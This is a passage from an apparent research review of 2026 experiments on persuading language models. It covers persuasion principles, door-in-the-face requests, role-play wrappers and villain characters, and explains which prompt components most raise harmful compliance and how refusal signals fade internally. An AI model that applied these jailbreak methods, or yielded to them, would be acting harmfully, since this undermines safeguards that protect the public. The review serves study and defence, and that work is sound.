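A model can also have a reason to turn down a legitimate request. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) created such a situation with 15 models in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In each game, one model asked for a donation and another held $100, which it could give away if that seemed reasonable but should mostly try to keep. Each model played both roles against every other, for 1,049 games in total.

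The researchers told the model asking for money to raise it for one identifiable person in need in half the games, and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. The contrast comes from research on the identifiable-victim effect, which is very small or absent in the best evidence from human studies. The instruction did change the appeals, with a named person appearing in 79.9% of messages for one person and 43.5% of those for a group.

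The models obtained nearly the same share of the money when they asked on behalf of one person (19.8%) as when they asked on behalf of a group (22.0%). The difference is not statistically significant, and its direction is the opposite of what the identifiable-victim effect predicts. Part of it may come from a technical fault, because 35 of the games about one person ended at once when a model failed to respond, and the researchers counted these as games in which nobody gave anything.

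Sadab and colleagues used an equivalence test to find out how large an effect the experiment could have missed. They first chose the smallest effect that would matter, 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, or about $6.50 a game. The method then tests whether the true effect could be at least that far below zero and whether it could be at least that far above. If the data make both unlikely, the true effect probably lies between the two limits.

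In this case the estimate was −0.07 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.03. The interval lies within the limits of ±0.2, so the test rules out effects of that size or larger. The test would fail with limits of ±0.15 because the interval extends below −0.15. The upper end of the interval implies that any advantage from focusing on one person was probably worth no more than about $1.10 a game.

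The test doesn't rule out an effect of storytelling in general. Both instructions invited the model to make up a narrative, and many of the appeals for a group also named someone, so the test compared two kinds of story. To learn whether a story helps at all, the researchers would have needed appeals that gave the same facts without a story. The instruction to keep the money may also have made any appeal less likely to work.

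The amount given depended far more on the model holding the money, which accounted for 47% of the variation, than on the model asking for it, which accounted for 2%. Without the models that never lost and the two that the researchers had trained themselves, the figures were 22% and 4%. The holders that kept the most money tended to refuse the first request.

Further training changed this behaviour. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone and almost never declines anything. As a holder, it went from giving away 12% of its money to 84%. They also trained a smaller model on 842 replies from holders that had kept all their money, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. Neither set of examples targeted dying wishes or any other storytelling convention. A model's readiness to grant a harmless request can therefore depend heavily on a few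 hundred or a few thousand examples late in training.

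## Experiments with requests that models are trained to refuse

In May 2026, Meincke and colleagues published an experiment with requests that models often refuse, unlike the harmless tasks in the earlier experiments. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each set to reason before answering. Each of the six requests asked for instructions involving a different legally restricted substance.

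The researchers took candidate requests from official US lists, sorted them by category and drew one from each, after a pilot had ruled out those that the models always refused or always granted. This guards against choosing requests on which persuasion happens to work. But excluding those requests limits the findings to borderline cases, because persuasion might not work on a request that a model always refuses.

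For each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a matched control. They tested both versions with six requests on three models, running 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in total.

### Scoring partial answers

Newer models often hedge instead of plainly agreeing or refusing, so Meincke and colleagues scored each reply as no, partial or full compliance. A reply counted as full compliance if it gave a substantive method with specific figures. Partial compliance resembled a bread recipe that lists flour, water and yeast but gives no amounts or oven temperature.

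Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the headline rates count any reply that complied "in some capacity". A higher rate could therefore reflect an increase in complete answers, vague ones or both. Either would show that a model had become more willing to comply, but a vague outline is much less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* counts partial compliance as a kind of refusal, which would have made the rates lower in both conditions.

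Another language model scored the replies. To check its scores, two people independently rated a random sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation also measures only whether the model and the people put the replies in a similar order, so the model could still have been more lenient than the people.

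If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, they shrink the measured difference, so the true effect is larger. The comparison would be misleading only if the persuasive wording changed how the judge assessed the replies.

### From 35.3% to 51.3%

The overall rise in compliance, from 35.3% with the matched controls to 51.3% with persuasion, can also be given as an odds ratio. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, and the ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other:

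Odds ratio = (51.3 / 48.7) / (35.3 / 64.7) = 1.053 / 0.546 ≈ 1.9

Persuasion therefore raised the odds of compliance by a factor of about 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that the odds more than doubled, which is slightly more than these percentages give. The reported figure may be higher because it comes from a calculation that allows for differences between models and requests, which can produce a higher ratio.

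Odds ratios help compare effects when the baseline rates differ. The table gives both measures for each principle, with the ratios calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | A close relative is asking | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
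| Social proof | Other people commonly want the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | A famous expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble for the model | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |

Each row pools 18,000 conversations. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Without the commitment principle, the average rise would be about 12 points instead of 16. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because each principle's result depends on how they worded it.

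The commitment here is something the model did earlier in the conversation, unlike a promise that a character made before the story began. Its control is also less well matched than the others, because it contains only the question, while the persuasive version also contains an earlier exchange with a full answer to a similar request, which the model can use as a pattern.

A preliminary study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), *Call Me A Jerk*, had found a much larger effect. They asked one older model, GPT-4o mini, either to insult the user or to give instructions about a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33% to 72%, an odds ratio of about 5. They scored each reply only as yes or no.

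The researchers attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to the use of larger, reasoning models and to the earlier study's easier request, the insult. The second reason is doubtful because in 2025 persuasion raised compliance almost as much for the restricted substance (38 points) as for the insult (39 points). The model probably mattered more than the request. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle already had 100% compliance without persuasion, and 10 stayed at zero with it. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

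The 2026 models' reasoning sometimes included statements that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet", and that the team had to make its time pressure less obvious. If the same is true of stories, a heavily emotional deathbed scene could produce less compliance than a restrained one.

### When only the person asking changes

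The prompts for authority and unity are short scenes in which the model plays a character and another character asks it for the restricted instructions. Only the person asking changes. In the unity scene, that person is either a stranger or a close relative. In the authority scene, it is either a stranger or a famous scientist. Both versions of the authority scene mention the scientist, so the name alone can't explain the difference in compliance.

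These prompts come closest of any in the experiment to testing a storytelling convention. They add no instruction or argument for complying, and the two versions are almost the same length. Yet compliance rose from 23% to 45% when a relative asked and from 25% to 35% when the scientist did. Knowledge at Wharton describes a larger rise, from 6% for the stranger to 66% for the relative, in Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request. That is one of 18 combinations of model and request, and the average rise across all 18 was 22 points.

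In stories, people do things for their family that they wouldn't do for a stranger, so the pretraining account would predict the unity result. But a stranger who asks for something restricted is also more suspicious than a relative, and a famous scientist probably has a legitimate use for the answer. Both results could therefore come from what the scene implies about the requester's intent, which was also the most serious rival explanation for the dying wish.

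A harmless request would help separate the two explanations. If a character is more willing to write eight lines about a lighthouse for a sister than for a stranger, suspicion of the stranger is an unlikely reason. Experimenters could also keep the restricted request and compare the relative with an old colleague whom independent readers consider just as trustworthy.

The model's position in a hierarchy may matter, as well as the asker's. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports on simulated conversations in which AI systems with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests.

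### Scenes can also make a model less willing

The control for commitment was the question with no scene, and models complied 47% of the time. When a stranger in a scene asked the same question, they complied only 23% and 25% of the time. The models and requests were the same, and each figure comes from 9,000 conversations, so chance can't explain the gap.

The scenes with a stranger drew about half as much compliance as the plain question. They should have drawn more if fiction loosened a model's rules in general, or if refusal training didn't apply to requests inside a scene, so the result counts against the view that any story helps. The rate only got back to 45% with a relative asking, and it stayed at 35% with the scientist. On average, a user who switched from the plain question to either persuasive scene would have gained nothing.

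The fall has at least two possible explanations. Developers know that people use role-play wrappers to get around refusals, so post-training may have made models more likely to refuse requests framed this way. Or the model may continue the scene plausibly, and a sensible character would turn a stranger away. In one published example, the model writes that it would "politely decline", which could be the character or the assistant speaking. The second explanation would fit the pretraining account, which predicts that some stories lower compliance.

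Two other controls gave the model a character to play but involved no stranger. The compliance rate was 19% with one and 57% with the other, which made the request sound routine. So neither the stranger nor the role-play is enough to explain the pattern, and small details of a scene seem to matter a great deal. However, the researchers did not set out to compare the controls with one another, and the prompts differ in several ways.

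### Asking for less after a refusal

The door-in-the-face technique begins with a large request that the model refuses, followed by a smaller one, whereas commitment begins with a request that the model grants. For example, someone who wants an eight-line poem from a friend might first ask for a book-length one, and ask for the eight lines after the friend refuses. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to a small request after refusing a large one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the small one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller effect, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15.

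Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried the technique on nine models. The small requests were 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Models mostly declined these because they would be guessing, not because an answer would be dangerous. In the main condition, the model replied to an exaggerated version of the question and then received the small version, worded exactly as it was when Jordan asked it directly.

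Jordan's team ran each question ten times per condition. Two judge models from other developers scored the replies, and a reply counted as compliant only if both judged that it gave what the user asked for. Partial answers did not count as compliant, which made the standard stricter than in the persuasion experiment. The team also labeled 100 replies by hand. Where the two judges agreed, their label matched the human label in 91% of cases.

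| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change from asking directly, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
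| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique increased compliance in four models and reduced it in three. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted similar shares of the direct requests, but their compliance changed in opposite directions, so the starting rate doesn't explain the difference. The models that complied less apparently didn't recognise the technique either, since none of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic.

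Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on a different topic before the small one. This alone raised compliance by about 17 points on Opus 5 but lowered it on five other models. On all nine models, compliance was at least slightly higher when the large request was related to the small one. So backing down from a larger version of the same request seems to raise compliance on every model, while the effect of having just refused something depends on the model. Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with their own refusals. A model that has declined to give a factual ranking of every agency can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself.

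Partial compliance makes the largest result harder to interpret. Opus 5 clearly refused the large request in only 57.5% of conversations, and in many of the others it gave part of the ranking. It answered the small question 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97% of the time in the other conversations. In those others, it had often already given much of the answer to the small question, which is closer to commitment than to door-in-the-face. Among conversations with a clear refusal, the gain was still between 27 and 34 points, depending on how Jordan weighted them.

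The gain did not carry over to requests from public test sets. Most of these asked for something a person could use, such as instructions or a text to send, and no model became significantly more willing to provide it. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these requests to ask only for an explanation of the same topic, the models granted 263 of them every time. Changing the request affected the models' willingness far more than changing the text before it, so a study of stories that doesn't hold the request fixed could mistake the request's effect for the story's.

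In a smaller test of sympathetic reasons, Jordan wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether the answer would benefit other people or the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the requests that would benefit others and 76.5% of those that would benefit the user. The difference is well within the margin of error, so a good cause had no measurable effect on this one model, although the data can't rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

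### Controls that have an effect of their own

In Jordan's third condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. This lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, although the condition looks like a fairer control than asking directly because it also puts one exchange before the request.

If Jordan had used this control as the baseline, the conclusion would have changed for five of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5's fall of 16 points would have become a rise of 13.5, and GPT-5 mini's insignificant rise of about 5 points would have become one of nearly 40. In both cases, most of the apparent success would have come from the choice of control. This need not happen elsewhere, since a harmless opening question had little effect on responses to the requests from public test sets.

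A control can also raise compliance and hide an effect. In the 2025 persuasion study, GPT-4o mini answered the bare question about the restricted substance 0.7% of the time. It answered the same question 99.9% of the time in the control for liking. Something in that control, perhaps the friendly tone it needed to match the version with praise, was enough to raise compliance by itself. Praise could not raise the rate noticeably higher, and the study found no effect of liking on this request. If the version with praise had been compared with the bare question, praise would have appeared to raise compliance by 99 points.

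Compliance with the other control prompts for this request ranged from 1.0% to 85.4%, so the average of 38.5% is a poor guide to any single prompt. Only the control for commitment simply asked for the prohibited action, although Dolan writes that the controls in this study all did. In the 2026 experiment, compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread of 38 percentage points, which is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

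Even a plain question may get a harmful answer. In *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests recast as art criticism, a classifier judged the answers harmful in 62% of the framed attempts and 42% of the plain ones.

For the dying wish, this means also running the plain request and comparing its compliance rate with that of the grief version. If grief without the wish raised compliance to nearly 100%, the wish could add nothing measurable, and researchers would need a less sympathetic control or a harder request. If grief lowered compliance, a wish that only restored it to the plain request's level would look persuasive.

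### Where the effect might come from

Meincke and colleagues attribute the effect to social patterns in the training text, including leniency towards family, and to annotators who reward polite, cooperative replies. The 2025 paper explains the role of the training text separately for each principle. For authority, it proposes that titles and credentials often come shortly before words of acceptance, so mentioning them makes an agreeable continuation more likely.

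The experiment can show that these cues change what finished models do, but not where the models learned to respond to them, because the researchers did not examine any training text or test a model before its post-training. Finding the effect in models from three developers doesn't identify the source either, since developers use similar kinds of text and post-training.

The researchers also argue that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion worked even though the models reasoned first. But all three models reasoned in every conversation. To learn how reasoning affects persuasion, they would have had to run the same models with reasoning switched off.

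Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, while a survey of AIs had no effect. That would fit a habit learned from human writing. However, their own 2025 social-proof prompts told an older model how many other AI models had agreed to insult the user, and a high figure raised compliance from 90.4% to 95.8%, so that model, at least, seems to have followed the example of other AIs.

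A model might also give a human-like result because it recognises a famous experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether one open model shared the human tendency to choose a safe option when a problem describes gains and to gamble when it describes losses. The model showed almost no such tendency until the prompt named the effect. It then chose the safe option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. It did the same with invented scenarios, so it was not just recalling a textbook figure. Recognition is probably not the main explanation for the persuasion results, because those prompts did not name the principles, and models that spotted a tactic tended to resist it.

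The door-in-the-face results are harder to explain simply as habits absorbed from people. People become somewhat more willing to agree to a request after refusing a larger one, and a model that had only picked up that pattern should do the same. Four models did, but three became less willing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction from the same developer's larger models. Models may still learn the pattern from pretraining text, but differences in training or in the models themselves can evidently reverse it.

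## Role-play studies: which part of the fiction matters and what changes inside the model

In the persuasion experiments, a short scene could make models more or less willing to help, depending on details such as who was asking. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li measured the effect of each part of a role-play wrapper, then examined what the parts change inside the model.

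### One request in eight versions

Each wrapper has three parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model an identity and an assignment. The scenario surrounds the request and places it in an invented situation. The closing instructions follow the request and set the task, the rules and the answer format. Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight versions, from the plain request to the complete wrapper. The request is worded the same way in all eight.

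A prompt for the lighthouse poem could have a ship's poet as its persona, a storm in which the captain wants eight lines as its scenario, and a demand for rhymes and a title as its closing instructions. To find out what the storm adds to the instructions, a researcher would compare the version that has both with the one that has only the instructions.

The researchers tested 457 harmful requests from two public test sets, using four wrappers, on four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B). Another language model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and other. Harmful compliance meant concrete help towards a harmful goal, even if partial. The table gives the averages for the first three models.

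| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

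Any two parts of the fiction together raised harmful compliance far more than any one part alone. Across all four models, adding the scenario raised compliance by 38.4 points when the instructions were already there, and adding the instructions raised it by 53.7 points when the scenario was already there. The scenario's effect was 35 points larger with the instructions than without them, which implies that the scenario alone added only about 3 points and the instructions alone about 19. Together they added about 57 points, compared with about 22 if their separate effects had simply added up.

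Adding the persona to a scenario with instructions raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points. The persona's effect partly overlaps with those of the other parts, so this figure doesn't make it the least important. In the three-model averages, the persona raised compliance by 31 points when added to the scenario alone and 25 when added to the instructions alone, but only 14 when added to both.

The version with a persona and a scenario but no closing instructions is the closest to a pure story. It reduced refusals to about 24%, the same as the scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was lower (50.5% against 65.8%) because more of the answers were neither refusals nor real help. Fiction alone was often enough to stop these models from refusing, but they supplied the requested content more often when the prompt also included instructions on what to produce. Counting only refusals would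 have missed this difference.

Closing instructions are not a storytelling convention, so extra instructions could explain much of the complete wrapper's effect. Length could also contribute, since no version replaced a part with neutral text of the same length. *Voices Across Registers* (2026) used rewritten prompts to separate the effects of length and polish from those of literary register.

The labels are another source of doubt, because the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. The researchers recalculated the effects as if every uncertain answer and every answer in the "other" category had the least favourable label. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still add at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario at least 17.9. But the persona's effect could lie anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points, and the extra effect of combining scenario and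 instructions could disappear. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but the persona's 12.4-point effect is much less certain than the two larger effects.

The researchers matched the harmful requests with harmless ones, which showed how much a wrapper can change the task. When Llama received the harmless requests inside one wrapper's scenario and instructions, only 14.3% of its answers were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off topic. The judge also found harmful content in 31.4% of the answers, although the user hadn't asked for any. The researchers can't tell whether the model drifted towards harm or the judge misread ambiguous answers. If the model drifted, some of the content counted as compliance with the harmful requests comes from the wrapper and would have appeared whatever the user asked.

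### Between the request and the answer

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates that list layer by layer. The researchers averaged these states for the harmful requests and for their harmless matches, then subtracted one average from the other. This contrast is a rough measure of how differently the model treats the two kinds of request. They computed it in two places, on the words of the request and on the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's answer, which the model processes just before it starts writing.

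They then compared the contrast inside a wrapper (w) with the contrast for plain requests (p):

Score = (w · p) / (p · p)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

On the first test set, when a model refused the plain request but not the wrapped one, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused the wrapped request, the score at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The other test set showed the same pattern. So the distinction between harmful and harmless was still present when the model processed the request, but it had faded by the time the model began to answer, and it faded most when the model no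 longer refused.

This pattern arises partly because the models process text from left to right, so closing instructions after the request cannot affect the model's internal states at the words of the request. The score at the request would stay the same even if those instructions completely changed how the model would respond.

To test whether the fading matters, the researchers restored the missing difference at the point where the answer begins, without changing the prompt. With the most effective settings, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 again refused 71% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and wrapper. In Qwen3, the same edit restored every refusal for one wrapper and almost none for another. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers tested each edit on the same requests they used to calculate it.

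Another set of edits undid the effect of one part of the wrapper at a time. This time, the researchers built the edits with one set of requests and tested them on another. Without the persona, undoing the scenario's effect lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These edits made the two models more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

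A narrower edit in Llama was more selective. It changed only the output of three attention heads, small units that carry information between tokens. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. However, the researchers tested this edit with the wrapper that had already made most of the harmless answers useless, so it could do little further damage to them.

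The internal results don't settle which theory of role-play is right. If a story shifts weight from the assistant to another character, the distinction between harmful and harmless might matter less to that character. If refusal works partly like a content filter, the fictional wrapper might weaken the filter's input. In both cases, the model's internal contrast between harmful and harmless would fade before the answer, and the researchers did not measure which character the model was voicing.

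The comparison of plain requests with complete wrappers is also flawed, because for three of the models only the plain requests came with a short system message (a background instruction that usually comes from the developer). Averaged over the wrappers, refusals fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% for plain requests to between 0% and 10.4% for wrapped ones. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusals still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on one test set and from 41.0% to 5.9% on the other, so removing the message is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The same flaw affects the internal scores, but not the comparison of the eight versions.

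All four models are small by current standards, and all four wrappers used professional settings, such as historical analysis. No character was dying, had made a promise or had to break a rule to save a life. The experiment shows that parts of a fiction can have a far stronger effect together than separately, so any test of a dying wish would have to account for how it combines with the rest of the story.

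### Taking part in a story and reading one

Continuing a story is a different task for a model from only reading it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar difference using eight pieces of harmful advice about risky investments or extreme sports instead of stories. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's replies in a series of exchanges, and the prompt ended where the next reply would go. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents for the model to consult.

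The model then answered 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with conversations than with documents for the investment advice, and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. With documents, the share was under 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice tested on each subject. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's social support after the conversations, but suggested learning the language gradually and building up a community after the documents.

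Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68% when the researchers asked the model to carry on in the style of documents containing harmful material. The same request with safe advice of matching length produced no misaligned answers. Exchanges labeled as negative examples, or as other people's cases, had no effect, so the question-and-answer layout alone was not the cause. To give misaligned answers, the model needed harmful material and had to treat it as behaviour to continue.

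This suggests that a dying wish should influence the model more when it writes the grandson's reply than when it reads about him and then answers as itself, because only the first task asks it to continue the story rather than use it as information. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same bedside scene in both forms, each paired with a version that keeps the grief but leaves out the wish. If the wish raised compliance more when the model wrote the grandson's reply, the convention's force would come from taking part in the story.

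This experiment is limited evidence about stories, however. Liu and colleagues measured bad answers to unrelated questions, not whether a model grants a request, and their material had no plot. They also point out that ordinary instruction following could explain the result, since a model that follows its context will behave badly when the context is bad. The gap was also smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

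The apparent source of the advice mattered for Grok but not for Gemini. When Liu and colleagues asked for the same style to continue, Gemini complied whether the advice appeared as its own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool. Grok gave misaligned answers in 35.2% of cases when the investment advice appeared as its own replies, but in under 2% when it came from a tool. In a related test on Gemini, a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero.

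Asking a model to take part in a scenario doesn't always make it more likely to comply. In a small test within the role-play experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used 32 requests and changed one instruction so that Llama had to either carry out an activity within the scenario or analyse it. Llama refused every request when told to carry out the activity, and fewer than half when told to analyse it. Taking part can make a harmful request more obvious, because the model has to perform the harmful act instead of commenting on it.

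### Good characters refuse more often than bad ones

The effect of role-play may also depend on which character the model plays. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave models 80 fictional characters to play, 20 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons (such as Superman), flawed but good characters (Sherlock Holmes), egoists (Jack Sparrow) and villains (Voldemort). The researchers matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited that character, for 400 cases in all.

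The researchers ran the tasks alone, with the character added, and inside a scene written for that character. The table shows how often two of the eight models gave a harmful answer.

| Character | Qwen3-32B, character only | Qwen3-32B, with scene | DeepSeek V3.2, character only | DeepSeek V3.2, with scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task alone) | 58% | – | 46% | – |
| Moral paragon | 40% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
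| Flawed but good | 40% | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Egoist | 77% | 84% | 70% | 78% |
| Villain | 90% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

Both models were less likely to give a harmful answer when they played a good character than when they played no character, and more likely to when they played an egoist or a villain. Most of the effect came from the character. The scene usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than ten points, but it made Qwen3 considerably safer when the model played a good character.

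This result supports the pretraining account more strongly than the wrapper experiment does, because fiction moved compliance in both directions. If role-play simply bypassed safety training, playing Superman should have bypassed it too. The result also fits the idea that a model continues a character's behaviour plausibly, since paragons would refuse harmful requests that villains would accept. But describing a character as selfish or cruel also works as an instruction to behave that way, and a model could follow it without having been trained on any novels. The main comparison also does not hold the request fixed, because the different levels had different tasks, though Qin and colleagues checked for this, partly by swapping tasks between paragons and villains.

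The results for good characters are the most relevant to dying wishes, promises and heroic rescues. A devoted grandson or a loyal friend belongs at the top of the scale, where role-play made harmful compliance rarer, so such a character is less likely to help an ordinary user get round a refusal. The study did not vary the characters' reasons, so it doesn't show whether this holds when a good character has a good reason to break a rule.

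### Why models make poor villains

Qin and colleagues took their characters from a test that Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Too Good to be Bad*. The test measures how faithfully a model plays a character, which is not what Qin and colleagues studied. It has 800 characters from scenes in literature, 200 at each level, including Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* as a paragon and the young king Joffrey Baratheon as a villain. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and leaves the model to continue.

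A language model then lists every moment that doesn't fit the character and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is:

Score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Including T compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer scene. A character who speaks four times and has two lapses, of severity 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

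The models averaged 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is also where harmful compliance jumped in the study by Qin and colleagues. In one scene, two scheming immortals should have tried to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. Yi and colleagues think safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression.

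This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea that a story replaces the assistant with whatever character it describes. If the replacement were complete, the model should play a villain as well as it plays a hero. It doesn't, so part of the assistant seems to remain. This result doesn't contradict the finding that villains give more harmful answers, because a model can produce harmful content and still play the villain badly.

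Yi and colleagues blame safety training, while Rigby and colleagues point to how common kind characters are in human writing. The test's data allow a rough check of the second explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of the full collection of 54,591 portrayals, so scarcity could explain why models play them badly. But egoists make up 27.5%, more than the paragons at 23.6%, and models still play egoists much worse. Scarcity therefore can't account for the largest drop in performance, at least if the pretraining text has similar proportions. The collection is only a sample of literature, and a language model assigned the moral levels, so this counts against the storytelling explanation without ruling it out.

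The evidence that safety training makes models worse at playing villains also has gaps. Yi and colleagues note that Claude models rank high for general conversation but low as villains, which they attribute to strong safety training. However, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3 scored lowest as villains, and the study did not measure how much safety training any model received. It also tested only finished chat models, so it can't show how well the same models played villains before post-training.

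The results for individual traits are mixed too. In the longer version of the paper by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), the villains' traits with the highest penalties included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which fits the safety explanation. But among the most common traits, loyalty also had high penalties at every moral level. Loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. Safety rules don't forbid a model to play a loyal friend, so some characters may be harder to write for other reasons. Deceitful characters are a plausible example, because the model has to keep track of both what the liar believes and what the liar says.

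Post-training seems the likelier cause of the drop, since it fits the sharp change at the point where characters start to put themselves first. It is still unclear how much of the drop comes from refusal training and how much from a general tendency to be agreeable.

### When a model notices the harm and complies anyway

Qin and colleagues investigated why characters comply by examining the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They used psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify harmful acts to themselves. A language model checked each piece of reasoning for eight kinds of justification and for any sign that the model that wrote it had identified the request as harmful.

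When Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.2 played villains in the written scenes, their reasoning showed recognition of the harm in 54% to 66% of cases and contained what the researchers call moral justification in 90% to 94%. Only 3% to 8% of cases included the excuse that the story was just fiction and so did no harm. GPT-OSS-20B showed recognition of the harm in 93% of cases but offered a moral justification in only 17%, mostly because it dropped the character.

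If these models had complied because they thought they were only writing a story, they should have said so often. They rarely did, and mostly wrote that the character would do what was asked. This suggests that staying in character matters more than a belief that fiction is harmless, at least when these models play villains.

The psychological label implies more than that. For Bandura, moral justification means presenting harm as serving a higher moral purpose. Qin and colleagues use the term for reasoning that the model must comply to stay true to its character, which is closer to an account of role-play than to a moral argument. In those three models, the reasoning also failed to mention the harm in over a third of the cases, so noticing the harm and complying anyway does not explain every case.

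Written reasoning may not reveal what led to the answer either. In 93.5% of cases, a judge who saw only the reasoning correctly predicted whether the model would comply. This shows that the reasoning is related to the answer, but not that the justification caused the compliance, since the reasoning may simply state a decision already made. Still, the evidence fits the internal measurements from the wrapper experiment, in which the distinction between harmful and harmless also remained at the request while the refusal disappeared. In that experiment, letting Qwen3 reason first only reduced harmful answers from 97.4% to 91.6% of the first test set when the wrappers were complete.

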